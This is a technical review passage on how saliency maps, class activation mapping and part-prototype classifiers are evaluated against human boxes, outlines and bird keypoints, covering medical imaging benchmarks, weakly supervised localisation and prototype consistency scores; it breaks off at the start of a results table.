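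### When the map is coarser than the tumour

The low pituitary scores might also have a simpler cause. Grad-CAM produces one value for each cell of a coarse grid and then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The peak of the enlarged map always lies at the centre of a cell, so Grad-CAM can't score a hit on a small tumour that lies between centres.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues examined this effect on brain scans from a different dataset. Pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.9 of a cell on an 8-by-8 grid. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour 1.3% of the time, about as often as a random pixel would. When they added a 30-by-30 grid from an earlier layer to their own method, its pointing score on pituitary tumours rose from 7.3% to 27.7%, although the classifier hadn't changed. They estimate that a tumour must cover about four cells for a single coarse layer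 to locate it reliably. The last stage of the network that Akter and colleagues used has a 12-by-12 grid at their image size, so a tumour covering 1.41% of the image would occupy about two cells.

Resolution doesn't explain everything. In the same data, gliomas and meningiomas covered similar numbers of cells (2.5 and 3.0), but the concentration of saliency in the tumour, relative to a uniform map, was 1.73 for gliomas and 4.20 for meningiomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest the difference comes from the evidence the classifier used. Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling beyond the outline. A classifier could reasonably use that swelling, and a faithful map would then score lower for showing it. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing the swelling from the images.

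### Chest X-rays and the human benchmark

The second group of radiologists in CheXlocalize provides a human score to compare with the heatmaps' scores. Saporta and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2022, tested seven saliency methods on networks that detected ten findings, including diseases and support devices such as tubes. Each heatmap came from an ensemble of 30 networks. They measured overlap with the reference outline by intersection over union, as well as a hit rate, which is the pointing game applied to X-rays. For the hit rate, the second group of radiologists also marked the single point that best represented each finding.

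Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods on both overlap and hit rate, but how it compared with the radiologists depended more on the score used. On average, it was 24.0% worse than they were by overlap and 29.4% worse by hit rate. By overlap, it beat them on atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material), with more than twice their score on consolidation. By hit rate, it didn't significantly beat them on any condition. The heatmaps tended to mark larger areas than the radiologists did, which may explain part of this difference, because diffuse maps can score well on overlap but poorly on hit rate.

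A classifier can detect a finding accurately even when its heatmaps locate it poorly, as happened with support devices. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the classifier scored the one with the device higher about 97% of the time, but the heatmap's peak fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases. Saporta and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether poor localisation came from the model or from the saliency method.

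In an earlier study, Arun et al. (2021) applied eight saliency methods to X-rays showing pneumonia or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). They concluded that the use of saliency maps in medicine needed more scrutiny, according to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*.

Later researchers have reused the outlines with different scoring rules. Saporta and colleagues counted only findings the classifier had detected correctly, so that its mistakes wouldn't count against the heatmaps. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) also included false alarms and missed findings in its average overlap, which mixes errors of classification with errors of location. It chose the cut-off for each heatmap by maximising overlap with radiologists' outlines on a separate set of X-rays. Saporta and colleagues had tried similar tuning and found that it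 made no significant difference to their comparison with radiologists.

Some researchers still use a heatmap's appearance to judge faithfulness tests. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* compared methods by keeping only the parts of an X-ray that each map ranked highest and recording the network's prediction. One gradient method scored 0.735, a random mask 0.683, Grad-CAM 0.594 and Score-CAM 0.491. The researchers thought Grad-CAM and Score-CAM produced more focused heatmaps, and they advised caution about the metric because it disagreed with their visual analysis. But an unfocused map may still be faithful, so the disagreement isn't evidence against the metric.

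### A better localiser that explains less

Chest X-rays all show roughly the same anatomy in the same position, so a map can score well by highlighting the place where a disease usually appears. Qiu measured this effect on 984 boxes from ChestX-ray14. He converted each heatmap into a box, then made control boxes of the same size by shifting it, centring it or placing it at random. A box counted as correct if its intersection over union with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1. Grad-CAM averaged 53.3% across the eight findings, and the best control for each finding averaged 36.3%. For enlarged hearts, a control box was correct every time on a related overlap score. Grad-CAM reliably beat the controls on four of the other seven findings.

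To check that this was a fair test, Qiu applied it to the second group of radiologists in CheXlocalize. The radiologists beat controls matched to their own box size on four to seven of the seven or eight usable findings, depending on how he set up the comparison. Grad-CAM did so on only two or three on the same X-rays, so its weak results are not just due to the task being impossible.

Qiu also built a new map, PACE, that shows how localisation and faithfulness can diverge. PACE starts with class activation mapping, which for these classifiers divides the class score exactly among the cells of the grid. It then multiplies that map by a second one, which measures how unusual each patch looks compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network that was trained without disease labels and has no connection to the classifier.

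To measure faithfulness, he covered each cell of a 16-by-16 grid with the image's average brightness and recorded how much the classifier's score changed. He then correlated the size of these changes with the values in each heatmap.

| Map, for the same DenseNet-121 classifier | Boxes located correctly | Correlation with the effect of covering |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 52.7% | 0.223 |
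| Grad-CAM | 56.9% | 0.205 |
| PACE | 63.6% | 0.154 |

The map that located disease best was the least faithful by this test. It was also the least faithful on two other classifiers and on CheXlocalize. This comparison is easier to interpret than the brain scan experiment because only the map changes, not the classifier. The result makes sense because the second map adds information about where disease might be, but none about what the classifier used.

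The evidence has some weaknesses. All the correlations are low, and covering parts of an image has the usual problems of a removal test. The ranking of the three maps in a deletion test changed with the classifier, and PACE's lead in localisation disappeared when Qiu changed the rule for turning a heatmap into a box. He concludes that PACE is a localiser and doesn't explain the model.

### Directing a reader to the disease

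A radiologist's outline, like an object box, is the right standard when the question is about location. Clinically, it can be used to test whether a heatmap would direct a reader to the disease, for example to a small nodule. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) uses the CheXlocalize outlines to test whether language models that accept images can locate findings.

Heatmaps still locate findings much less accurately than radiologists do. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on NIH X-rays and tested them on 520 findings from CheXlocalize. The peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. Points marked by radiologists fell inside the outline for 88.8% of findings.

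Hospitals might also want to use heatmaps to flag predictions that may be wrong because the highlighted area makes no anatomical sense. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. A new patient's X-ray has no lesion outline, so they used software to outline the chest and measured how strongly the saliency concentrated there. They then calculated how often a correct positive prediction scored higher than a false alarm, where 50% is chance.

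At the NIH, the figure was 48% for the convolutional network and 52% for the transformer. The models' confidence did better, at 65% and 66%. In Hanoi, the heatmaps were somewhat informative for the convolutional network (62%), but confidence was still better (69%). Adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at the NIH made the detector worse in Hanoi. More concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but with fewer in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think that much of this reversal came from differences in which findings the network flagged at each hospital.

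They explain that the results were generally weak because confident false alarms also come from strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest. Their measure was much coarser than a lesion outline, and they didn't study how radiologists would use the heatmaps, so a more detailed check by a human reader might work better. Lesion outlines can't test this, because a false alarm has no lesion to outline. In their study, 47% to 66% of positive predictions were false alarms, depending on the model and hospital.

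## Boxes and pseudo-boxes in weakly supervised object localisation

Weakly supervised object localisation is the task of finding objects in photographs with a model trained only on image-level labels. A training photograph might be labelled "duck", for example, with nothing to mark where the duck is. At test time the model has to produce a box around the duck, which researchers score against a human-drawn one. The task is attractive because training needs no boxes, but researchers still used boxes to choose their methods' settings, which made it hard to tell how much the methods had improved.

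### From a class score to a box

Most methods build on class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016. It applies to classifiers with a simple final stage. The convolutional layers turn the image into a stack of grids, each recording where some feature occurs. The classifier averages each grid to a single number and takes a weighted sum of these averages as the class score. Write g(d, i, j) for the strength of feature d at position (i, j), and W(c, d) for the weight of feature d in the score for class c. Then:

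score for class c = sum over d of W(c, d) × [average over all positions of g(d, i, j)]

The weighted sum and the average can change places without affecting the result:

score for class c = average over all positions of f(c, i, j)

where f(c, i, j) = sum over d of W(c, d) × g(d, i, j)

The class score is therefore the average of a grid of local scores, and that grid is the class activation map.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, interpret CAM as a classifier of image patches, with each position in the grid giving the score for one patch. Training compares only the average of these scores with the image's label, but each score comes to approximate p(duck | patch), the probability that a photograph contains a duck given that it contains this patch.

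To get a box, a researcher rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, keeps the pixels above a threshold τ, and draws the tightest box around the largest connected group. The box usually counts as correct if its intersection over union with the human box is at least 0.5.

### Why image labels are not enough

Suppose the probability of "duck" is 0.8 for a patch showing a duck's head, 0.7 for its body, 0.4 for water, 0.3 for its feet and 0.1 for dirt. No threshold separates the duck from its surroundings, because any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water. A threshold of 0.35, for example, keeps the water and drops the feet.

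Choe and colleagues, who use this example, proved a general version. Even if a method knows these probabilities exactly, a perfect threshold exists only if every object patch is at least as strongly associated with the class as every background patch. For the duck, this requires:

p(duck | feet) / p(duck | water) ≥ 1

By Bayes' rule, the ratio on the left equals:

[p(feet | duck) / p(water | duck)] × [p(water) / p(feet)]

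When the condition fails, they call the task ill-posed, because image labels alone do not determine which patches belong to the object. Their example is duck photographs from Flickr, which contain far more water than feet. The condition fails only if the object patch also occurs without the class and the background patch is the better clue to the class. If patches that look like duck feet appeared only in photographs of ducks, p(duck | feet) would be 1 and the ratio could not fall below 1, however much water the photographs contained.

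In the formula, adding photographs of lakes without ducks raises the ratio because it makes water a weaker clue. Adding duck photographs with clearly visible feet also helps. Both changes alter what the classifier learns, so they could improve the boxes without making the map a more accurate account of the classifier. The map that gave water 0.4 already described the evidence in the original data accurately.

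### How boxes returned as settings

A classifier needs only the most distinctive parts of an object, so CAM may mark a duck's head and miss most of its body. Five methods published between 2017 and 2019 changed the training to make the maps cover more of the object. Hide-and-Seek hides random patches of the training images. ACoL and ADL erase the highest-scoring regions so that the network has to find others. SPG trains the network with rough foreground and background masks derived from its own activations. CutMix pastes patches from one image into another and mixes their labels.

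On CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the reported share of images with both the right class and a correct box rose from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it rose from 43.6% to 48.7%.

But the new methods also had new settings, such as how much of the image to erase, and researchers can't tell from image labels which setting gives the best boxes. Choe and colleagues found that Hide-and-Seek had chosen the threshold by "observing a few qualitative results". Other researchers had compared settings on the test set itself. Looking at a few pictures also uses information about location, even if nobody draws a box.

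The supplement to *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* describes how each method set its threshold. CAM used 0.2 and CutMix 0.15, while SPG searched over a range of values. The ADL paper didn't discuss the threshold, but its code used 0.2, with some variation between networks. Some researchers divided each map by its maximum, while others also shifted its minimum to zero, so the same threshold could select different pixels.

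Using a threshold of 0.2 for every method wouldn't make the comparison fair either. On one photograph of a duck, the best threshold was 0.15 for CAM, 0.25 for Hide-and-Seek and 0.35 for ACoL. CAM's scores were concentrated on the duck's face, while the other two maps were more spread out. A fixed threshold produces a larger box for a map with more high values, which can look like better coverage of the object. Lowering the threshold on CAM's map might have produced an equally good box. For the duck, CAM's best box was better than ACoL's, with an intersection over union of 0.73 against 0.66.

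Researchers still choose thresholds by eye. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) describes a method for radar images that keeps pixels above 45% of the map's maximum because this gave "satisfactory localization results". At 30% the box included too much background, and at higher thresholds it covered only part of the target. The paper acknowledges that one fixed threshold may work poorly for some images.

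### Scores without a fixed threshold

Choe and colleagues proposed two scores that don't depend on a threshold chosen beforehand. For datasets with boxes, they defined:

BoxAcc(τ) = share of images whose predicted box at threshold τ is correct

MaxBoxAcc = the highest value of BoxAcc(τ) over all thresholds

For datasets with full object masks, they used pixel average precision (PxAP). At each threshold, with pixels counted across all the test images:

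precision(τ) = object pixels above τ / all pixels above τ

recall(τ) = object pixels above τ / all object pixels

PxAP = sum over successive thresholds of precision × increase in recall

PxAP is the area under the precision-recall curve. It depends on how well a map ranks object pixels above background pixels, not on the actual values. Both scores use the map for the correct class, so a classification error doesn't lower them.

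MaxBoxAcc scores every method at its own best threshold, but it finds that threshold using the test boxes. It therefore measures how good a method's boxes could be, and a user without annotated boxes should expect worse results. Choe and colleagues later introduced MaxBoxAccV2, which averages over three levels of required overlap (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7) and considers every connected group of pixels instead of only the largest.

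### The comparison with equal validation data

Choe and colleagues argued that some location labels were unavoidable, so they gave every method the same number and kept the labelled images separate from the test set. For each method, they trained models with 30 random combinations of settings on each of three network designs, and chose the combination that localised best on these validation images. There were 10 validation images per class for ImageNet and about 5 for CUB. The search on OpenImages, a third dataset, which has object masks, also used 5 per class.

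They also used the same validation images to train a simple network that separates foreground from background. This few-shot baseline tests whether a handful of location labels is more useful for training than for tuning. A second baseline always places the object at the centre of the image.

The table gives the averages over the three network designs. The rows for the five later methods show the difference from CAM in percentage points.

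| Method | ImageNet (MaxBoxAcc) | CUB (MaxBoxAcc) | OpenImages (PxAP) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Few-shot baseline | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |
| Centre baseline | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 52.3 |

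None of the five methods improved much on CAM. The few-shot baseline beat all of them on average in every dataset. Its lead on CUB was large partly because every photograph there shows a bird, so one labelled image per species already provides 200 examples of the same kind of object. On ImageNet, the baseline needed 8 to 10 images per class to overtake CAM.

The settings mattered much more than the choice of method. On CUB with ResNet50, MaxBoxAcc had a standard deviation of 7.9 points across the random settings for CAM and 11.9 points for ACoL. On CUB, 66% of the random settings did worse than the centre baseline. A researcher who could use boxes to choose settings therefore had a large advantage over one who couldn't.

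Choe and colleagues initially kept the version of each model that localised best at any point in training. They later decided that these early peaks were mostly noise and repeated the comparison with the final versions and MaxBoxAccV2. All five methods then scored 0.3 to 2.0 points below CAM overall, and the few-shot baseline again led, with 71.9 to CAM's 61.2.

The conference paper called the recent improvements "illusory". The longer journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), says only that they may overestimate the actual advances. The softer wording seems right, because the comparison also gave all methods the same training time, which was less than ADL had in its original paper and lowered its classification accuracy. The five methods had no clear advantage under these conditions, but the experiment doesn't show how much of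 each earlier gain came from boxes.

### Machine-made boxes for validation

Labelling the ImageNet validation images required 18,532 boxes. Drawing them by their extreme points, at seven seconds each, would take about 36 hours. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) object that a practitioner who has such boxes no longer faces the weakly supervised task, and they ask what happens without them.

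One alternative is to choose the model with the best classification accuracy and set the threshold by Otsu's method, which divides each map's values into two groups that are as uniform as possible. With this approach, CAM's localisation accuracy fell from 70.4% with real boxes to 33.0% on CUB, and from 64.1% to 46.3% on ImageNet.

Most of that loss came from the threshold. CAM scored 67.0% on CUB and 61.5% on ImageNet when the model was still chosen by classification accuracy but the threshold was chosen on the test boxes. One exception was F-CAM, a method that produces full-resolution maps. Choosing its model by classification accuracy reduced its CUB score from 89.8% to 25.0%, even with the best threshold.

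Murtaza and colleagues therefore generated pseudo-boxes, which are boxes produced by software to replace human annotations. They tried three sources:

- Selective Search merges neighbouring regions of similar appearance and proposes many boxes, without any training.
- A region proposal network also proposes many boxes, but it learned to do so from human boxes in other datasets.
- CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, produces an activation map from the class name. Otsu's method turns the map into regions, and the largest box becomes the pseudo-box.

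For Selective Search and the region proposal network, they kept the top 20% of boxes by score, discarded those that did not contain the peak of a trained classifier's CAM, and took the highest-scoring box that remained. This reverses the pointing game, which uses a box to judge the peak. The peak was a good guide to the bird's location, falling inside the real box in 98.7% of the CUB validation images.

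On CUB, the resulting boxes had an average intersection over union with the real boxes of 71.2% for the region proposal network, 68.8% for CLIP and 40.0% for Selective Search. The next table shows how well these boxes worked for choosing both the model and the threshold. All figures are percentages of correct boxes on the test images. SAT is a 2023 method that adds an object-locating component to a vision transformer.

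| Source of validation boxes | CAM, CUB | CAM, ImageNet | SAT, CUB | SAT, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 69.2 | 63.9 | 90.9 | 69.5 |
| Region proposal network | 68.9 | 62.9 | 91.7 | 64.8 |
| CLIP | 68.0 | 63.9 | 89.9 | 69.1 |
| Selective Search | 22.8 | 45.9 | 28.0 | 57.1 |
| None (classification accuracy and Otsu's method) | 29.4 | 46.8 | 70.2 | 66.2 |

CLIP's boxes were nearly as useful as human ones in all four columns. The region proposal network's boxes did equally well except for SAT on ImageNet, where they lowered the result by 4.7 points. Using Selective Search's boxes was worse than using none.

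Selective Search failed mainly at setting the threshold. When Murtaza and colleagues used it only to choose the CAM model, and set the threshold on the test boxes instead, accuracy recovered to 61.2% on CUB and 63.6% on ImageNet. A likely reason is that choosing a model requires only a roughly correct ranking, whereas a threshold fitted to boxes of the wrong size reproduces that error. But poor boxes can also distort the ranking. For ADL on CUB, the model chosen with Selective Search reached only 32.1% even with the best threshold, compared with 75.8% for the model chosen with human boxes.

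Further experiments support choosing models with rough labels. Murtaza and colleagues randomly resized, shifted and reshaped the human boxes, and selection still worked well at high levels of distortion. In the 2025 version, they added two sets of microscope images of tissue. For the colon cancer images, they shrank the human masks used for selection by up to 90%, and PxAP stayed between 67.7 and 70.6, compared with 69.8 for the original masks. However, random distortions are easier to tolerate than a consistent bias, and shrunken masks still lie on the right tissue.

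Pseudo-boxes can be good for choosing models and still give a misleading estimate of accuracy. On the CUB validation images, CAM scored higher against CLIP's boxes than against the human ones. CLIP's boxes, like CAM's, come from an activation map, so the two may share some errors. Murtaza and colleagues needed the human boxes in the test set to find out whether selection had worked.

Their results also update the comparison by Choe and colleagues. With human boxes for validation, SAT beat CAM by 5.6 points on ImageNet, so later methods did make progress, though some of the difference may come from SAT using a transformer and CAM using ResNet50. MaxBoxAcc can also be high when boxes are imprecise, because a box that barely passes the overlap threshold counts the same as a perfect one. SAT reached 92.1% on CUB with an average intersection over union of only 73.7%.

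### Whole objects and partial evidence

If a classifier identifies a bird by its belly, a faithful map marks the belly, while the box or mask covers the whole bird. This mismatch is especially likely in datasets such as CUB, where every image contains a bird. Features that all birds share don't help the classifier there, so it can rely on the parts that distinguish species.

In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad (2025) examine this conflict in weakly supervised segmentation, where researchers use saliency maps as rough masks to train a system that outlines objects. They compared several explanation methods for the same ResNet50 classifier. On CUB, Score-CAM's maps had an average intersection over union of 0.56 with the object masks, but a score of 0.92 for locating the object. For Kernel SHAP, which estimates the contribution of image regions by hiding combinations of them, the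 figures were 0.31 and 0.82. We would expect such a gap if a map correctly marked a small part of the bird, but a noisy map could produce the same figures, so they don't show which maps were faithful.

Somani and Prasad also replaced human masks with the output of SAM2, a general-purpose model for outlining objects. They combined several saliency maps, marked the highest-valued points as likely object and the lowest as likely background, and gave these points to SAM2. The resulting masks scored 78.4% on PASCAL VOC, close to the 79.4% they list for a system trained on human outlines. They attribute this to SAM2's ability to correct and extend the maps, so a map can help find an object without covering it.

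They also measured how much of SAM2's mask each explanation covered. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60% on average. Because SAM2's prompts came from the explanations, its masks partly depend on the explanations they are used to evaluate. If a map pointed at the wrong object, SAM2 could outline that object, and the mask would then agree with the map.

A classifier can be trained to produce fuller maps, but Somani and Prasad warn that this changes its reasoning. Hide-and-Seek and the erasing methods are designed to make that change. A network trained without seeing a bird's head may learn to use the wings instead. A wider map would then be accurate for the new network but still a poor explanation of the original one.

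Somani and Prasad suggest at one point that segmentation quality could serve as a diagnostic for explanations. This is hard to reconcile with their warning that a map with poor overlap may accurately describe a biased classifier.

### Tuning and scoring with the same kind of label

Labels used for tuning affect a result as much as labels used for scoring, but they are easier to overlook. The chest X-ray dataset ChestX-ray14 has no separate validation boxes, and Qiu acknowledges that he made every design choice for his PACE maps on the same 984 boxes he used to score them. The usual threshold of 0.5 also put CAM at a disadvantage, because CAM's boxes had a median of 5.9 times the annotated area, compared with 1.4 times for PACE. When he raised CAM's threshold to match the box sizes, PACE's lead fell from 10.8 points to 5.0. On CheXlocalize, PACE trailed CAM by 5.6 points at the shared threshold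 and led by a statistically insignificant 1.3 points after he adjusted the box sizes.

A method that needs no boxes for a new model may still have used them during its development. *Bits, Not Boxes* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. Only some layers of such a model attend to the object a question is about, and an earlier method, ViCrop, used boxes to find the best layer. The paper's method, WhereBits, instead compares where each layer attends when given the question and when given a general request to describe the image, and it gives more weight to layers where attention changes more. On COCO, the peak of its map fell on the right object for 72.3% of questions, compared with 73.1% for the layer chosen with boxes. Fu and colleagues used labelled COCO images to set three constants, but they disclosed this, froze the constants and then tested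 the method on new models and higher resolutions.

Choe and colleagues kept the tuning boxes separate from the test boxes, which prevents a method from fitting the test set. But choosing the settings that produce the best boxes still favours maps that cover the object, regardless of what the classifier relied on.

The search can also select a poor classifier, because localisation often peaked early in training, before the networks had learned to classify well. When Choe and colleagues applied CAM to a VGG network on CUB, the model they selected drew a correct box in 71.1% of test images but identified the species in only 26.8%.

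## Bird keypoints as a test of part prototypes

A box around a bird can't show whether a classifier uses the bird's head or its wing. The CUB photographs also come with finer labels called keypoints, each a single pixel marking one of 15 parts: the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail, throat, and the left and right eyes, legs and wings. Researchers use keypoints to check classifiers that compare patches of a photograph with stored prototypes. Keypoints can show whether a highlighted region is the head, but not whether the classifier's evidence came from that region.

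### How ProtoPNet works

Chaofan Chen and other researchers introduced ProtoPNet, one of the first classifiers of this kind, in 2019. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe how it classifies a photograph:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors. In their version the grid is 7 by 7, and each vector is a list of 128 numbers describing one location.
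2. Each species has its own prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. The model compares every prototype with every vector in the grid.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest similarity it found anywhere in the grid.
4. The model multiplies these similarities by a set of weights and adds them up into a score for each species.

Write d² for the squared distance between a prototype and a feature vector. Then:

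similarity = log [ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7.

Training first adjusts the network and the prototypes to bring at least one patch of each photograph closer to a prototype of the right species and to move all patches away from the prototypes of other species. Next, it replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training photograph of its species, so that a user can view the prototype as part of a real photograph. Finally, it adjusts the weights between prototypes and species. These start at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 otherwise, and a penalty pushes the negative ones towards zero.

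Some prototypes match the background. Chen's team added a pruning step to remove them, but Schlinge and colleagues found little difference between the pruned and unpruned models on CUB and concluded that the pruning hadn't worked well.

ProtoPNet shows a user where a prototype matched by enlarging the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, consider the reasoning of such models correct by design, because the model computes its prediction from the same similarities it displays. Their one exception is the step that turns a feature vector back into a piece of the image.

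Enlarging the grid assumes that the vector in the top-left cell describes the top-left of the photograph, and Schlinge and colleagues list this assumption as a disadvantage of the method. In a deep network, a vector may also depend on pixels far from its own cell. So even when the similarities are summed correctly, the claim that the evidence came from the bird's head may be wrong.

### The consistency and stability scores

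Researchers used to support their prototypes with a few example pictures, which are easy to cherry-pick. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with two scores based on keypoints.

They take every test photograph of the prototype's species, find the peak of the enlarged similarity map, and draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around it. A part counts as found if its keypoint lies inside the box. For prototype p and part i:

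a(p, i) = photographs with keypoint i inside the box / photographs in which keypoint i is visible

A prototype is "consistent" if a(p, i) is at least 0.8 for some part. Then:

consistency score = consistent prototypes / all prototypes

For the stability score, they add random noise to each photograph and draw the box again:

stability score = average over prototypes of [ photographs whose box contains exactly the same keypoints before and after the noise / all photographs of the species ]

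They tested ProtoPNet with five convolutional networks. The last column gives the consistency of their own improved design. All figures are percentages.

| Network | ProtoPNet, consistency | ProtoPNet, stability | ProtoPNet, accuracy | Improved design, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 70.6 |
| ResNet152 | 28.3 | 56.7 | 78.0 | 62.1 |
| VGG19 | 31.6 | 60.4 | 78.0 | 56.5 |
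| DenseNet121 | 24.9 | 58.9 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| DenseNet161 | 21.2 | 58.2 | 80.1 | 72.0 |

By this measure, at least two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes didn't consistently match one body part. A prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo, for example, matched the wing in one photograph, the belly in another and the feet in a third. The improved design scores each species using only its own prototypes, and trains the deep layers to keep the spatial layout of the earlier layers.

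Huang and colleagues also reported that more accurate part-prototype models generally had higher consistency and stability, which they thought made sense because a model that compares a head with a stomach should make mistakes. Later results weaken this argument by showing that a model can recognise birds well even when its prototypes almost never stay on one part. In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) retrained several methods on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. With five prototypes per species, ProtoPNet identified 88.2% of birds correctly, although only 1.3% of its prototypes were consistent. The improved design reached 90.1% accuracy with a consistency of 67.8%.

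### What a 72-pixel box contains

Huang and colleagues crop each photograph to the bird, as in ProtoPNet. If the cropped image is 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the 72-by-72-pixel box covers about 10% of it. Each cell of a 7-by-7 grid is then 32 pixels wide, so the box spans more than two cells in each direction.

Seven of the 15 keypoints (the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and both eyes) lie on or next to the head, so one box can easily contain several of them. A prototype that matched the beak in some photographs, the crown in others and the throat in the rest might have an eye inside its box nearly every time. It would then count as consistent, even if the explanation wrongly presented it as a beak prototype.

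Large parts have the opposite problem. A wing can stretch across half the image but has only one keypoint. A prototype that always matched a white bar near the wing tip, 40 pixels to the side of the keypoint, would miss every time. These misses would be an artifact of the test, because the prototype always compares the same piece of wing.

Separate keypoints for left and right can also make a prototype count as inconsistent when it always finds the same kind of part. Suppose a species has 30 test photographs, of which 9 show only the left wing, 9 only the right and 12 both. A prototype always lands on a wing keypoint, and chooses each side equally often when both are visible. It therefore lands on the left wing in 15 of the 21 photographs that show it, which gives a value of 0.71, and the value for the right wing is the same. Both values are too low, so the prototype counts as inconsistent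 unless another keypoint falls in the box often enough.

Dividing by the number of photographs that show a part avoids penalising a prototype when the part is hidden, but it can also make the test too easy. If only five photographs show a particular leg, a prototype can pass with four hits. Because the score takes the best of 15 parts, one rarely visible part can decide the result. Photographs of one species often show similar poses, so a box fixed at the centre of every cropped image would be a useful baseline, as it was in the pointing game.

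The stability score also has a weakness, because it counts a box with no keypoints before or after the noise as unchanged. A prototype that always matched the same empty corner of the background would therefore be perfectly stable. This may explain why some models in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues scored much higher on stability than on consistency. With three prototypes per species, Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes can shift their pieces to follow a bird's pose, had a stability of 80.0% and a consistency of 0.95%. The original ProtoPNet had a similar combination of scores, and its example heatmaps in the comparison lie mostly outside the bird.

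Huang and colleagues also measured stability without keypoints, by requiring the boxes before and after the noise to have an intersection over union of at least 0.8. A box that moves only sideways can shift by at most 8 pixels under this rule. ProtoPNet's stability on ResNet34 fell from 53.8% to 35.1%. Noise designed to disturb the prototypes reduced the original keypoint-based score to 26.2%. The ranking of the six methods stayed the same, except that two closely matched ones swapped places. The absolute figures therefore depend heavily on the rule, but the ranking seems more robust.

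Box size has a similar effect on a related measure, "distinctiveness", which Zhu and colleagues compute as 1 minus the average overlap between the boxes of a species' prototypes. When they enlarged the boxes from 36 to 90 pixels, their own method's score fell from 98.6% to 89.6% and that of an older method, TesNet, fell from 85.5% to 71.2%, but the order of the methods stayed the same. ProtoPNet scored only 11% to 12% at every size, so its prototypes for one species mostly marked the same place. Researchers could also check the consistency score at several box sizes.

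Even scores with the same name may not be comparable. Schlinge and colleagues adapted consistency by averaging the percentages for different parts instead of taking the highest. If the average includes all 15 keypoints, a prototype whose box always contains only the tail scores 1/15, or 6.7%, while one whose box always contains five head keypoints scores 33%. The change rewards the crowded boxes that make the original score too lenient. A related measure, purity, checks whether the same part appears in the ten patches most similar to a prototype. According to Nauta and Seifert, it reached 93% for one model on CUB, but it leaves out weaker matches, where a prototype is more likely to match a different part.

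Nauta and Seifert's more basic objection is that a prototype may represent a colour, texture or shape that has no keypoint. If a classifier recognises a species by patches of blue wherever they occur, a faithful prototype for blue will match the wing in some images and the back or tail in others, so it will fail the consistency test.

### Evidence from outside the credited part

Better boxes and more keypoints would measure location more accurately, but the evidence at a location may still come from elsewhere in the image. This is a particular concern for vision transformers, which represent each patch of a photograph as a token, a list of numbers updated in a series of blocks. In each block, self-attention lets every token draw information from all the others, so the token at the wing may soon contain information about the head or the branch behind it. If a prototype matches that token,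 the explanation attributes the match to the wing, even if the match depends on the head or the branch.

Such misplaced credit is called leakage. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured it in *Keeping Parts Honest* with what they call an isolation audit. They passed each region named in an explanation through the trained network with all other patches removed and recorded how well the classifier still worked. They also retrained the last blocks under this restriction to find out how accurate the classifier could become.

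A further test works on the pixels. Write e(n) for the evidence that a classifier credits to region n. Then:

retained evidence = sum over n of |e(n) after removing region n| / sum over n of |e(n)|

If the evidence came from the region, most of it should disappear when the region's pixels are removed. The table gives the results on CUB in per cent. To measure the retained evidence, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced each region with the image's average colour. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT adapt the prototype idea to transformers, PDiscoFormer learns a fixed set of parts shared by all species, and the last row is the method of Zhu and colleagues.

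| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, regions isolated | Accuracy, retrained in isolation | Retained evidence |
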